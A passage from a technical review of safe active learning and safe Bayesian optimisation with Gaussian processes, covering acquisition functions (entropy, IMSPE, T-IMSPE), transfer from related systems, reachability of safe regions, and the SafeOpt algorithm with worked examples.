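In the second test, random queries with the joint model did better than the entropy rule with separate models, so modelling the correlations mattered more than choosing the queries well. But Li and colleagues had generated the data from the same type of joint model, which gave the joint model an advantage.

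The engine data are a better guide. The outputs were hydrocarbons and oxygen in the exhaust of a petrol engine, and the safety constraint was an upper limit on temperature. Here the choice of queries mattered most. After 107 readings, the error was 0.85 with the full method, 0.93 with separate models and 1.23 with random queries. The full method's queries were safe 99.2% of the time with the constraint and 85.6% without it. This was an easy safety problem, since 80% of the candidates were already safe.

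Li's group also extended the shrinking-uncertainty theorem to several outputs and to Matérn kernels. Their theorem assumes fixed hyperparameters, but their experiments re-estimated them after each query. Both this theorem and Zimmer's apply only to queries inside the current safe set. They would hold even if the safe set never grew beyond the seed, so they don't guarantee that the loop explores.

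### Why entropy leads to the edges

Predictive variance generally rises with distance from the data, so the largest variance in the safe set is usually at its edge. If f and q are the same function in the earlier example of a single reading of 2, the constraint at α = 0.05 admits inputs up to 0.94 lengthscales away. The standard deviation rises up to that limit, where it reaches 0.77, so the entropy rule places the next query there. In Li's first simulated test, 27% of the queries were safe under the entropy rule alone, compared with 96% when the constraint was added.

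Early in a run, this tendency is useful because a reading at the edge of the safe set is the most likely to bring new inputs into it. The loop therefore explores even though the acquisition function has no exploration term. This exploration is a side effect, because the entropy rule scores a reading only by how much information it gives about f. If f is already well known near the part of the boundary where the safe set could grow, the rule may choose queries elsewhere. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, 2022) instead scores each query by how much information it gives about the safety constraint.

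The same tendency wastes measurements at the edges of the input range. A measurement gives information about nearby inputs, but at the end of an interval half of these inputs lie outside the range. At a corner of a seven-dimensional box, only 1/128 of them lie inside.

Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer illustrate this in *Future Aware Safe Active Learning* with an interval from −1 to 1, a lengthscale of 1 and one existing reading at 0. The entropy rule puts the second reading at −1, but a reading at −0.532 would minimise the average variance over the interval. With a noise variance of 0.01, a second reading at −1 reduces the average variance from 0.26 to 0.115, while one at −0.532 reduces it to 0.092.

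### Averaging over the whole range

The alternative is to score a query by how much it would improve predictions elsewhere. This requires a set of reference points r where accuracy matters. Let σ²(r | x) be the variance at r after another reading at x. We can compute this variance from the GP before taking the measurement.

One such score is mutual information, which for a single reference point is

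½ log(σ²(r) / σ²(r | x)).

With one reference point and constant noise, the best place to measure is the reference point. With several, the usual approach is to average the score over them. Researchers originally used mutual information to place fixed sensors at a finite number of possible sites, where the reference points are the sites without a sensor. Averaging over a continuous range is harder. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer found no closed form for the average, and when they approximated it with a finite set of points, the optimiser kept getting stuck near one of those points.

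The integrated mean squared prediction error (IMSPE) averages the variance itself, without the logarithm:

IMSPE(x) = ∫ σ²(r | x) dμ(r),

where μ says how much weight each reference point gets. The best query has the lowest IMSPE. The rules for normal distributions give

σ²(r | x) = σ²(r) − C(r, x)² / (σ²(x) + s²),

where C(r, x) is the posterior covariance between f(r) and f(x). Minimising IMSPE is therefore the same as maximising

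a(x) = ∫ C(r, x)² dμ(r) / (σ²(x) + s²).

A query scores well if its result is strongly related to the function's values at many other inputs. An isolated corner may have high variance but has low covariance with almost every other input.

Removing the logarithm makes the criterion depend on absolute rather than relative reductions in variance. Under mutual information, reducing a variance from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as reducing one from 1 to 0.5, because both are halved. Under IMSPE, the second reduction counts 50 times as much. IMSPE therefore better suits an engineer who cares about the typical size of prediction errors.

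IMSPE also has a closed form for the squared exponential and common Matérn kernels if the weights are uniform over a box or follow a normal distribution. The exact formula is worth using because approximating the integral can shift the best position. In the interval example, using 64 reference points moved it from −0.532 to −0.633, and even 1,024 points gave −0.536.

IMSPE is not better in every case. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer report that statisticians tend to use IMSPE and machine learning researchers tend to use entropy. Their preliminary experiments suggested that IMSPE works better when the hyperparameters are kept fixed, as statisticians usually do, and that entropy works better when they are refitted after each reading, as machine learning researchers usually do. A plausible explanation is that IMSPE uses the kernel to determine how far the information from each reading extends, which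 makes it more sensitive to a wrong lengthscale. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer describe their finding as lacking scientific rigour, so it justifies little more than trying both.

### Systems that change over time

Entropy has another weakness if the system changes during the experiment, for example because a sensor drifts. Measuring at the input with the highest variance now may help very little in predicting how the system will behave ten steps later, when the engineer still needs the model to be accurate.

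Time-aware IMSPE (T-IMSPE) therefore averages over future times as well as inputs. At time t, it chooses the input x that minimises

∫ σ²(r, t′ | x, t) dμ(r, t′),

where t′ runs from t to some later time. The experimenter can choose x but not t. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer looked ten steps ahead in their two synthetic experiments. Both had two inputs besides time, and both started with 8 readings and added 100 more.

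In the first experiment, the function rotated back and forth with a period of about 12.6 steps, and the safe region moved with it. T-IMSPE took 30% of the run to reach the median error that entropy reached after 50%, so it needed 40% fewer measurements. It did better than ordinary IMSPE for the first 30% of the run and slightly worse for most of the rest. Most of the gain over entropy therefore came from averaging over the inputs, and looking ahead helped mainly at the start.

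The second experiment had a strong drift. The safe region shrank by about half, while the range of the function's values grew more than 150-fold. No method could reduce the error much, but T-IMSPE kept it lower than entropy did throughout, and lower than IMSPE did at almost every point checked.

They also varied how strongly the first system changed, from 0 (no change) to 5 (the main experiment), with 25 runs at each level. Entropy gave lower errors at levels 0 and 1, and T-IMSPE from level 2 upwards. An experimenter has no reliable way to tell beforehand whether a real system changes enough for T-IMSPE to give lower errors. They tried using the fitted lengthscale for time as an indicator, but it was too weakly related to how much the system changed.

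### T-IMSPE on the injection system

In the injection system, which does not drift, the pressure depends on the last four settings. Here T-IMSPE averages the variance over all possible sequences of four settings, although the next query can change only the latest one. The aim is a model that is accurate for any driving pattern, including ones the system cannot reach in a single step.

Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer simulated the system with a known formula for the pressure. They started with 256 safe readings and added 1,000 more, one per step. Each step could change the engine speed by at most 80 revolutions per minute, because larger jumps make the system hard to control. Across 100 runs of each method, T-IMSPE reached the same average error after 250 steps as entropy did after 1,000.

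They also repeated the experiment with larger steps, with five runs per setting. "Recognised" is the share of truly safe test trajectories that the final model classified as safe.

| Method | Largest step (revolutions per minute) | Safe queries | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 80 | 97.5% | 18.3% |
| Entropy | 120 | 94.0% | 16.5% |
| Entropy | 161 | 90.3% | 9.2% |
| T-IMSPE | 80 | 99.0% | 38.5% |
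| T-IMSPE | 120 | 97.1% | 32.8% |
| T-IMSPE | 161 | 93.3% | 25.6% |

T-IMSPE was safer than entropy and better at recognising safe operation. Part of this is probably because it queried less at the edges of the safe set, where a step can easily end up outside. The optimiser also failed to find an acceptable query much more often with entropy. The methods reached, or nearly reached, the nominal safety of 97.7% only with the smallest steps, and both fell well short of it at the largest step. Even the best model recognised fewer than half of the safe trajectories.

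The size of the advantage partly depends on the baseline. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer used entropy to score only the next reading, whereas Zimmer's group had scored a ramp of five points in earlier work. A method that plans five steps ahead might have done better than one that always moves towards the most uncertain neighbouring setting, but the comparison did not include such a method.

### Learning only as much as the task requires

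All these acquisition functions are designed to make the model accurate. On a working plant, the model is usually a means to cheaper operation, and every exploratory step costs money. In *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026) propose a controller that explores only while better knowledge could still noticeably reduce its costs.

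Their example is a district heating network in which a central station sends hot water to five consumers. The controller uses model predictive control, repeatedly planning the water temperature for the next two hours and revising the plan as new measurements arrive. It predicts the plant's behaviour with a recurrent neural network, which keeps an internal state from one step to the next. Only the last, linear layer is uncertain. Bayesian linear regression updates this layer after each reading, which is equivalent to using a GP with a linear kernel on the internal state.

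Let w(x) be the half-width of the confidence interval for the plant's output in state x. It equals β times the standard deviation, with β chosen so that all the intervals hold together for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. While exploring, the controller minimises

operating cost + penalty × shortfall.

The shortfall is the amount by which w(x) lies below a chosen level ε, summed over the planned states. The plan must keep the entire confidence interval within the safety limits at every step. A state with uncertainty above ε counts as informative, and further uncertainty brings no extra benefit. The controller can therefore choose the informative plan with the lowest cost, whereas the entropy rule would choose the most uncertain plan regardless of cost.

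To decide when to stop exploring, the controller computes two more plans. The pessimistic plan must be safe for every output within the confidence intervals, and its cost includes a margin for the remaining uncertainty. The optimistic plan assumes the most favourable outputs that the intervals allow. If the two costs are far apart, better knowledge might save money, so exploration continues. It stops when the gap falls to

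ξ = 2LεH

or less. Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the cost as a function of the output, and H is the number of steps in the plan. From then on the controller follows the pessimistic plan, and it resumes exploring if the gap widens again, for example because electricity prices have changed.

Boca de Giuli and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the plant stays within its limits and each exploration phase ends after a finite number of steps. The planned cost is then within ξ of the lowest cost that a controller with perfect knowledge could achieve under slightly tighter limits. A smaller ε brings the cost closer to this optimum but requires more exploration.

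In a one-day simulation with δ = 0.01, the controller explored until about 4 a.m. and then concentrated on cost. No safety limit was violated. These were the production costs for the day:

| Controller | Cost |
|---|---|
| Constant water temperature of 80 °C | €7,458.89 |
| Learning controller | €7,207.62 |
| Controller with perfect knowledge | €7,199.90 |

Learning the model during operation therefore cost less than €8, and the controller still achieved 97% of the possible savings. But the test was favourable because the neural network's internal layers were exactly right from the start, leaving only 14 numbers in the last layer to learn. The initial guess for these was 30% of their true values. The safety proof also requires the internal layers to be correct, but on a real heating network they would contain errors that the confidence intervals do not cover.

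## How the safe set changes after each measurement

An example with one input dimension and two readings shows how the safe set changes as data arrive. The GP for q has zero mean and a squared exponential kernel with amplitude 1 and lengthscale 1, and the readings are noise-free. The tolerance α = 0.05 gives a margin of 1.645 standard deviations. For simplicity, f and q are the same function.

### Two readings worked by hand

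The first reading is z = 2 at x = 0. With k = exp(−x²/2), the model predicts a mean of 2k and a standard deviation of √(1 − k²), so an input passes if

2k ≥ 1.645 √(1 − k²).

Squaring both sides gives k² ≥ 2.706/6.706 = 0.4035. Since k² = exp(−x²), the safe set runs from −0.95 to 0.95. As before, the variance is largest at the ends of the safe set, so the entropy rule will query one of them. (This holds for a single reading. With several, the variance need not rise steadily away from the data, as *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out, though it often does while a safe set is expanding.)

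Suppose the loop queries x = 0.95. The model predicts 1.27 there with a standard deviation of 0.77, which leaves a 4.9% chance of a negative reading. Call the new reading z_2. The correlation between the two measured inputs is exp(−0.95²/2) = 0.637, and 1 − 0.637² = 0.594. Inverting the 2 × 2 kernel matrix gives each measured input a weight:

w_1 = (2 − 0.637 z_2)/0.594 and w_2 = (z_2 − 1.274)/0.594.

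Let a = exp(−x²/2) and b = exp(−(x − 0.95)²/2) be the kernel values between x and the two measured inputs. Then

mean = w_1 a + w_2 b

variance = 1 − (a² + b² − 1.274ab)/0.594.

If z_2 = 1.5, the weights are 1.76 and 0.38. At x = 1.59, a is 0.283 and b is 0.815, so the mean is 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81. The variance is 0.242 and the standard deviation 0.492. The mean is then 1.64 standard deviations above zero, which puts the new right-hand boundary at about 1.59. The same calculation for two lower readings gives:

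| Reading at 0.95 | w_1 | w_2 | Left-hand boundary | Right-hand boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet taken | – | – | −0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 1.76 | 0.38 | −0.96 | 1.59 |
| 0.3 | 3.04 | −1.64 | −1.18 | 1.06 |
| −0.2 | 3.58 | −2.48 | −1.26 | 0.81 |

A reading of 0.3 is safe, but it moves the right-hand boundary of the safe set by only a tenth of a lengthscale. A reading of −0.2 violates the constraint and removes the inputs between 0.81 and 0.95, which had passed one step earlier. This removal is expected behaviour. Those inputs passed because their estimated chance of being unsafe was at most 5%, and the new reading raises it above that. In the version of SafeOpt used for proofs, the safe set never shrinks, because the algorithm keeps the tightest bounds it has computed. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, drop this rule in their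 practical version.

The left-hand column shows that the safe set extends further left as the reading on the right gets worse, even though there are no measurements on the left. This is less intuitive, but it follows from the kernel's assumption that the function is very smooth. Under that assumption, a steep fall to the right of zero implies that the function is still higher a little to the left. The inference is correct if the kernel is right. If the true function has a narrow peak at zero, the violation on the right leads the algorithm to certify unsafe inputs on the left as safe.

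After a reading of 1.5, the standard deviation is 0.49 at the right boundary and 0.71 at the left, so the entropy rule selects the left boundary for the next measurement.

### Reach, lengthscale and refitting

For a single noise-free reading z and amplitude 1, the constraint admits inputs up to a distance of

r = ℓ √(ln(1 + z²/ν²)),

where ℓ is the lengthscale and ν is 1.645 here. The reach is proportional to the lengthscale but grows very slowly with the reading. To double the reach of 0.95, the reading would have to rise from 2 to about 10, while doubling the lengthscale does it at once. Low readings have very little reach: 0.18 lengthscales for a reading of 0.3, and 0.06 for a reading of 0.1. Exploration therefore slows to a crawl wherever the safety function approaches zero.

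Because the reach depends directly on the lengthscale, refitting the kernel can move the boundary about as far as a measurement does. In the example with readings of 2 and 1.5, the second reading was only 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction. Yet refitting the lengthscale by maximum likelihood, with the amplitude fixed at 1, raises it from 1 to 1.96, because two similar readings are most probable under a slowly varying function. This moves the right-hand boundary from 1.59 to 2.17. If the refit had produced a lengthscale of 0.5, the boundary would have moved inward to 1.30.

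Two readings are far too few to fit a lengthscale, but every run starts with few readings, and Schillinger's unsafe queries happened because such fits had overestimated the lengthscales. Berkenkamp's group instead choose the hyperparameters before the experiment and keep them fixed, because the kernel determines which data the algorithm collects, and refitting to those data can produce confidence intervals that no longer contain the true function. When they tuned a quadcopter's controller, they fixed the lengthscale at 0.05 for two parameters that each had a range of 0.7. Such a cautious choice requires more measurements, since each one adds less to the safe set.

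### Safe regions the loop cannot reach

Suppose an engine runs safely at low and high speeds but vibrates dangerously in between, and the seed set contains only low speeds. As the loop approaches the dangerous range, the safety readings fall towards zero, and each one certifies fewer nearby speeds as safe. The loop cannot measure inside the dangerous range, and beyond it the model returns to its zero-mean prior, which cannot certify any speed as safe. Further measurements at low speeds do not change this.

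Unmeasured ground is less of an obstacle than unsafe ground, because the algorithm can cross it in short steps as long as the readings along the way stay well above zero. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) similarly defines the largest reachable safe set by repeatedly applying a one-step expansion to the seed. An expert could supply a seed in each safe region, but would have to know beforehand where the regions are.

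Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, turn this into a theorem. Suppose there are N readings with noise variance s², scaled so that their squares add up to at most N. Consider an input x so far from all the data that its kernel value with every measured input is at most δ. The argument uses the posterior formulas for the mean and variance:

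1. The column c(x) has N entries of at most δ, so its length is at most √N δ.
2. Every eigenvalue of K + s²I is at least s², so multiplying by the inverse can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most 1/s². The column of readings has length at most √N. The predicted mean at x is therefore at most √N δ × √N/s² = Nδ/s².
3. By the same reasoning, the readings lower the variance at x by at most Nδ²/s².
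4. With amplitude v and a threshold of zero, the probability that q(x) is safe is at most Φ(Nδ/s² ÷ √(v − Nδ²/s²)).

As x moves away from the data, δ shrinks towards zero and this limit falls towards 50%. The argument doesn't depend on the acquisition function, so the result also applies to safe Bayesian optimisation. With several safety constraints, the limits multiply together and the explorable region may be even smaller.

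Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a one-dimensional function that has two safe regions more than 0.7 apart. They used 10 readings with a noise variance of 0.01, fitted a Matérn kernel with a lengthscale of 0.1256, and required a margin of two standard deviations. The limit reaches this margin at δ = 0.002, which for their kernel corresponds to a distance of 4.485 lengthscales, or 0.56. No input further than 0.56 from the data can pass, so the safe set cannot reach the second region.

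The theorem is weaker than this example suggests, because its limit depends on the number of readings, N. With 100 readings and the same kernel, δ would have to be 0.0002 and the distance would grow to about 0.72, which no longer clearly rules out a jump across the gap. But the limit describes a worst case in which every reading raises the mean at x. In practice a GP's reach is much shorter, about one lengthscale in the earlier example. When Li's group added more points to the first region, the safe set hardly changed.

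### Borrowing safety knowledge from a related system

Their remedy is to use data from an earlier experiment on a related system, which they call the source task. The new system is the target task. The source could be a simulation, where unsafe inputs do no harm, or an earlier unit of the same product. A multi-task GP models the safety functions of both tasks together, so a source reading can change the prediction for the target.

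The simplest version is a hierarchical GP. It treats the target's safety function as the source's plus a correction,

q(x) = q_s(x) + r(x),

where q_s and r have independent GPs with kernels k_s and k_t. Two source values then have covariance k_s(x, x′), as do a source value and a target value, while two target values have covariance k_s(x, x′) + k_t(x, x′). All the posterior formulas stay the same, with the source and target readings stacked in one column.

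A source reading gives information about the target at the same input, even when all the target data are far away. Suppose the source data show that q_s is 2 in some distant region, and the correction has a standard deviation of 0.5. The model then predicts a target value of 2 there, four standard deviations above zero, so the region passes the safety test with no target measurements nearby. The loop can query the region directly without entering the unsafe gap.

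Li and colleagues also tried a more flexible model, the linear model of coregionalization used earlier for several exhaust gases. It has two shared hidden functions and an added term for each task. It estimates from the data how strongly source and target are related, but needs more hyperparameters.

Berkenkamp's group had already used a similar idea for conditions that an experimenter cannot choose, such as a robot's battery level. They multiply the kernel over controller settings by a second kernel over these conditions. In their example, six readings under one condition were enough to certify settings as safe under another condition where no readings had been taken. Their guarantee still requires at least one setting known to be safe under every condition that occurs.

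### Computing the source part once

Source data are often plentiful, which makes the joint model slow. Fitting a GP requires a Cholesky decomposition, which factors K + s²I into a lower-triangular matrix times its transpose. With N_s source readings and N target readings, its computation time grows as (N_s + N)³, and each fit repeats it many times.

Li's group split the calculation. They first fit the source's hyperparameters to the source data alone and fix them. The source block of the matrix then never changes, so they compute its Cholesky factor L_s once. If K_st holds the kernel values between source and target inputs, and K_t those between target inputs, each later fit needs only

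B = L_s⁻¹ K_st

and the Cholesky factor of K_t + s²I − BᵀB. The work falls to the order of N_s²N + N_sN² + N³. With 500 source and 120 target readings, that is about a sixth of the full amount, ignoring constant factors. The saving in practice can be larger because there are also fewer hyperparameters left to fit.

The method requires that the source's hyperparameters can be identified from source data alone. The hierarchical model meets this requirement because k_s describes the source completely. In the coregionalization model, source data cannot separate the shared effects from the task-specific ones, so Li and colleagues always fitted the full model.

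### Tests on synthetic functions and engines

The experiments compared three transfer methods with ordinary safe active learning and with a method that learns the GP's prior from source data and then fixes it. Every method required a two-standard-deviation margin on the noisy reading, which gives each query a nominal 97.7% probability of being safe. The acquisition function was the sum of the entropies of f and q.

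Three of the tests used synthetic functions with at least two separate safe regions: random GP functions of one and two inputs, and the Branin function, a standard test function of two inputs. The hardest of the other tests used recordings from two different engines. The model had 13 inputs and had to learn hydrocarbon emissions, with a safety limit on temperature. The engine runs began with 500 source readings and 20 target readings, then made 200 queries. The table gives the average number of safe regions visited in the synthetic tests, and the share of safe queries and the time for the last fit in the engine test.

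| Method | Regions, one input | Regions, two inputs | Regions, Branin | Safe queries, engines | Fitting time, engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, source part precomputed | 1.79 | 2.77 | 2 | 93.6% | 19 s |
| Hierarchical, fitted in full | 1.78 | 3.00 | 2 | 94.7% | 503 s |
| Coregionalization, fitted in full | 1.78 | 2.68 | 2 | 91.0% | 4,358 s |
| Prior learned from source data | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1 | 76.5% | none during the run |
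| No source data | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1 | 95.4% | 10 s |

With source data in the model, the loop regularly found regions that the ordinary method missed. The ordinary method reached a second region in some of the two-input runs, so it can sometimes cross gaps that are narrow compared with the lengthscale. Precomputing the source part reduced exploration by almost nothing and cut the fitting time on the engine data by a factor of 27.

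On a three-input test function and on data from one engine prototype under two sets of conditions, transfer and the ordinary method both eventually covered the whole safe area, but transfer needed fewer queries. On the two-engine data, the hierarchical models also mapped the safe region faster than the ordinary method, but their emissions predictions were only about as accurate. The coregionalization model was overconfident about safety on this data until its second refit, after 100 queries, probably because it had too many hyperparameters for so few target readings.

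None of the methods reached the nominal safety level of 97.7% on the two-engine data, the most realistic of the six tests. At that level, between four and five of 200 queries should be unsafe. The ordinary method made about nine unsafe queries and the precomputed hierarchical model about thirteen. With transfer, exploration was faster but the rate of violations was somewhat higher.

The design of the other tests favored transfer. Li's group discarded synthetic functions unless at least two of the target's safe regions overlapped substantially with safe regions of the source. They measured prediction error over all the safe regions, including those the ordinary method never entered. For the engine prototype, they replaced the raw recordings with a simulator, a coregionalization model fitted to both data sets. The source and target were therefore related exactly as multi-task GPs assume.

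On the Branin function, adding source readings helped until there were around 100, when the benefit levelled off. In a separate test with 20 or 30 readings per source, using three source tasks gave much better results than using one, but adding a fourth helped little.

### When the source misleads

In the distant region discussed earlier, the source function is 2 and the correction has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the chance of danger under the model is about 0.003%. If the target's true value there is −0.5, the first query in the region is a violation. The standard deviation is estimated by comparing source and target where target data exist, which at the start is around the seed. Two engines may behave almost identically at low load but differently at high load, and no amount of agreement near a low-load seed would reveal the difference.

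If the source and target are unrelated, Li and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on the kernel. A model that contains the ordinary single-task GP as a special case can learn to ignore the source and perform about as well as that GP. A model without this special case may fit the target badly. The coregionalization model can ignore the source by setting its shared weights to zero. The hierarchical model, which did best in the experiments, always adds the full source function to the target and relies on the correction to cancel it.

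Learning to ignore a source also takes data. In *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026) tested how well multi-task GPs recover a known correlation between tasks. The true correlation was 0.80, and the model had eight readings from the target and eight from each source. On a five-dimensional test function, the average estimate over ten runs was 0.11, and in seven of the runs the model got the sign of at least one correlation wrong. On a six-dimensional function, the estimates reached +1 or −1 in six of ten runs.

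These were ordinary optimisation problems in which a bad query did no harm. With a safety constraint, an estimate too close to zero would mostly waste the source data. An estimate of +1 would make the target an exact copy of the source, up to scale. A wrong sign would be worse still, because the source's unsafe regions would then count as evidence of safety.

Hvarfner and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the limited information in the data. The readings provide at most (D/ℓ)^d independent comparisons between the tasks, however many there are, where D is the width of the region the readings cover, ℓ is the lengthscale and d is the number of inputs. A seed set about one lengthscale across therefore provides roughly one comparison, even if it contains 20 readings.

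They recommend giving each task its own mean and scale as model parameters, ruling out negative correlations, and measuring the target at inputs where source data already exist. When all eight target readings on the five-dimensional function were at source inputs, the average correlation estimate rose to 0.62 and only one run in ten had the wrong sign. A safe learning loop could likewise measure the target at source inputs inside its current safe set before relying on source data elsewhere. Better correlation estimates did not consistently improve optimisation, because repeating source inputs leaves fewer measurements for new ones.

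Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023), in *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, instead widen the confidence bounds to allow for an unknown correlation. They draw many possible correlation matrices from their posterior distribution, given the data, and find a set that contains the true matrix with probability at least 1 − δ. Their bounds hold for every matrix in this set. The half-width is the standard deviation times

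γ β^{1/2} + 2λ‖y‖/s,

where β^{1/2} is the largest multiplier that any matrix in the set would need if it were known to be correct. The factors γ and λ grow with the spread of the set, ‖y‖ is the length of the column of all readings, and s is the standard deviation of the noise.

The second term makes the guarantee very conservative. For ten readings of typical size 1 and s = 0.1, it is at least 63. Even at a measured input, where the standard deviation is at most about 0.1, the bounds would extend more than six units below the prediction, so a reading of 2 would not be enough to certify that input as safe. Lübsen and colleagues nevertheless report that, in simulations, their method needed far fewer measurements of the real system than other safe optimisers, provided the approximate model resembled that system closely enough.

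## SafeOpt: certified inputs, expanders and potential maximisers

When the goal is only to find the best safe input, the entropy rule wastes measurements on inputs that cannot be the best. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt queries an input only if the measurement could help certify more inputs as safe, or if the input could itself be the best.

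One example in the original SafeOpt paper is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury. A therapist chooses which electrodes to activate and measures how strongly the leg muscles respond. The therapist wants the strongest response, but bad configurations are often painful and can set back the patient's recovery, so every configuration tried must produce a response of at least h. The objective f is therefore also the safety function in this original setting, though later versions separate the two.

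The algorithm chooses inputs from a finite set D. It needs a kernel for the GP, a seed set S_0 and a Lipschitz constant L for f.

### Three sets and one rule

Before query t, the GP gives every input x the confidence interval

Q_t(x) = [μ(x) − β_t^{1/2} σ(x), μ(x) + β_t^{1/2} σ(x)],

where μ and σ come from the t − 1 readings so far. The multiple of the standard deviation is the square root of β_t, which must be large enough for all the intervals to hold at once. SafeOpt then intersects each interval with all the earlier ones for the same input:

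C_t(x) = C_{t−1}(x) ∩ Q_t(x).

The initial interval C_0(x) is [h, ∞) for seed inputs and the whole real line for all others. The lower and upper ends of C_t(x) are ℓ_t(x) and u_t(x), and its width is w_t(x). Each iteration has four steps.

1. **Safe set.** S_t contains every input x′ for which some x in S_{t−1} satisfies ℓ_t(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance. Even if f is as low as possible at x and falls as fast as possible from there, it is still at least h at x′.
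2. **Expanders.** G_t contains every x in S_t for which some x′ outside S_t satisfies u_t(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h. The test is the same except that it uses the upper bound, so x passes if a very good reading there could certify a new input.
3. **Potential maximisers.** M_t contains every x in S_t whose upper bound u_t(x) is at least as high as the largest lower bound in S_t. All other safe inputs are certainly worse than some input in the set.
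4. **Query.** SafeOpt measures the input with the widest interval among the expanders and potential maximisers.

The user can stop once no confidence interval at an input in G_t ∪ M_t is wider than a chosen accuracy ε. The recommended input is the one in S_t with the highest lower bound, which need not be the last one measured.

### One iteration on eight settings

The numbers in this example are invented. A stimulator has eight settings, one unit apart. The threshold is h = 1, and the response changes by at most L = 0.5 per unit. Settings 2 to 5 are already in the safe set. The table lists the true values, which the algorithm isn't given.

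| Setting | True value | Interval C_t | Width | Safe set | Expander | Potential maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 1.6 | 1.4 | no | – | – |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.4 | 0.3 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 0.2 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.9 to 2.4 | 0.5 | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.6 to 2.1 | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 1.0 | new | yes | no |
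| 7 | 2.1 | 0.1 to 2.6 | 2.5 | no | – | – |
| 8 | 2.6 | −0.5 to 3.0 | 3.5 | no | – | – |

Setting 6 joins the safe set because the response at setting 5 is at least 1.6, so the response at setting 6, one unit away, is at least 1.1. Setting 7 is two units from setting 5, so its guaranteed value is only 0.6 and it stays out.

Setting 5 is an expander because its response could be as high as 2.1, which would guarantee at least 1.1 at setting 7. Setting 6 is also an expander, because a response at its upper bound of 1.8 would guarantee at least 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 at setting 7. Setting 2 is next to the uncertified setting 1, but even a response at its upper bound of 1.4 would guarantee only 0.9 there, so measuring setting 2 cannot extend the safe set.

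The largest lower bound is 1.9, at setting 4. Only settings 4 and 5 have upper bounds at least that high, so they are the potential maximisers. Settings 2 and 3 are neither potential maximisers nor expanders, so SafeOpt does not query them.

Among settings 4, 5 and 6, setting 6 has the widest interval. It cannot be the best setting, because its response is at most 1.8 and setting 4 gives at least 1.9. SafeOpt still measures it, because the reading may show that its neighbour, setting 7, is safe. Suppose the new reading moves the GP's interval at setting 6 to between 1.6 and 1.9. Intersecting this with the old interval gives 1.6 to 1.8, and since 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, setting 7 becomes safe at the next iteration. The algorithm can then go on to setting 8, which is the best setting.

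The rule has no parameter for balancing exploration against optimisation. Berkenkamp and colleagues observe that it explores almost exclusively at first, because the widest intervals usually lie at the edge of the safe set. Once measurements at the edge come close to the threshold, the rule alternates between expanders and potential maximisers.

### Why the safe set only grows

In the earlier two-reading example, a disappointing reading removed some inputs from the safe set. The safe set can also lose inputs if β_t increases faster than the standard deviation shrinks, because the interval then widens. The intersection prevents both kinds of loss by ensuring that lower bounds never fall. An input that passes once then passes at every later iteration, so S_0 ⊆ S_1 ⊆ S_2 ⊆ ….

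Taking the intersection does not weaken the probability guarantee, because if f(x) lies in every Q_t(x), it also lies in their intersection. If the intersection is empty, at least one interval must be wrong. This happens, for example, when an early interval for some input runs from 1.2 to 2.0 and later readings move it to between 0.5 and 0.9. The algorithm has no rule for this case. An implementation that kept the old lower bound of 1.2 would go on treating the input as safe despite clear evidence of danger, so the sensible response is to stop the run.

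SafeOpt can also certify inputs directly from the GP. Sui and colleagues describe a variant that accepts x′ if either its own lower bound ℓ_t(x′) or the Lipschitz bound from a safe neighbour is at least h. This variant expands the safe set more aggressively and depends less on the choice of L. They add that in practice one can drop the Lipschitz test by setting L to infinity.

Either test can certify a setting that the other excludes. In the example, setting 6 passes the Lipschitz test, but the GP test alone would have excluded it because its own lower bound is 0.8. If L were 2 per unit, the Lipschitz test could not certify a neighbour of any of the four original settings, because even setting 4's lower bound of 1.9 would fall to −0.1 one unit away. A GP fitted to data with gentle slopes nearby might still certify the neighbour.

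*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises the Lipschitz test because safety depends on a constant that is usually unknown. A worst-case value derived from the other assumptions is typically so large that it prevents the safe set from expanding. The constant is also fixed across the domain and over time, whereas a GP's predictions can adapt where the function turns out to be smooth.

Setting L to infinity removes every expander under the original definition, because u_t(x) − L d(x, x′) is then always below h. Berkenkamp's group therefore use the GP to define expanders as well. They add a hypothetical measurement equal to the upper bound at x, recompute the model, and count the inputs that are newly certified as safe. This takes much more computation.

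They prove that their practical version, which omits the intersection, stays safe as long as the confidence intervals hold, but note that it is hard to prove it explores everything it could. Their work on tuning controllers nevertheless brought safe Bayesian optimisation into robotics, according to Stenger and colleagues.

### What a safe algorithm can reach

Since the best safe input may lie across an unsafe gap, Sui and colleagues define a fairer target than the global optimum. They ask which inputs one could certify after learning f to within ε at every input already certified. For a set S of safe inputs, one step gives

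R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x in D : f(x′) − ε − L d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}.

Repeating this step from the seed set until it adds no new points gives the reachable set, R̄_ε(S_0). The reachable optimum f*_ε is the largest value of f on this set.

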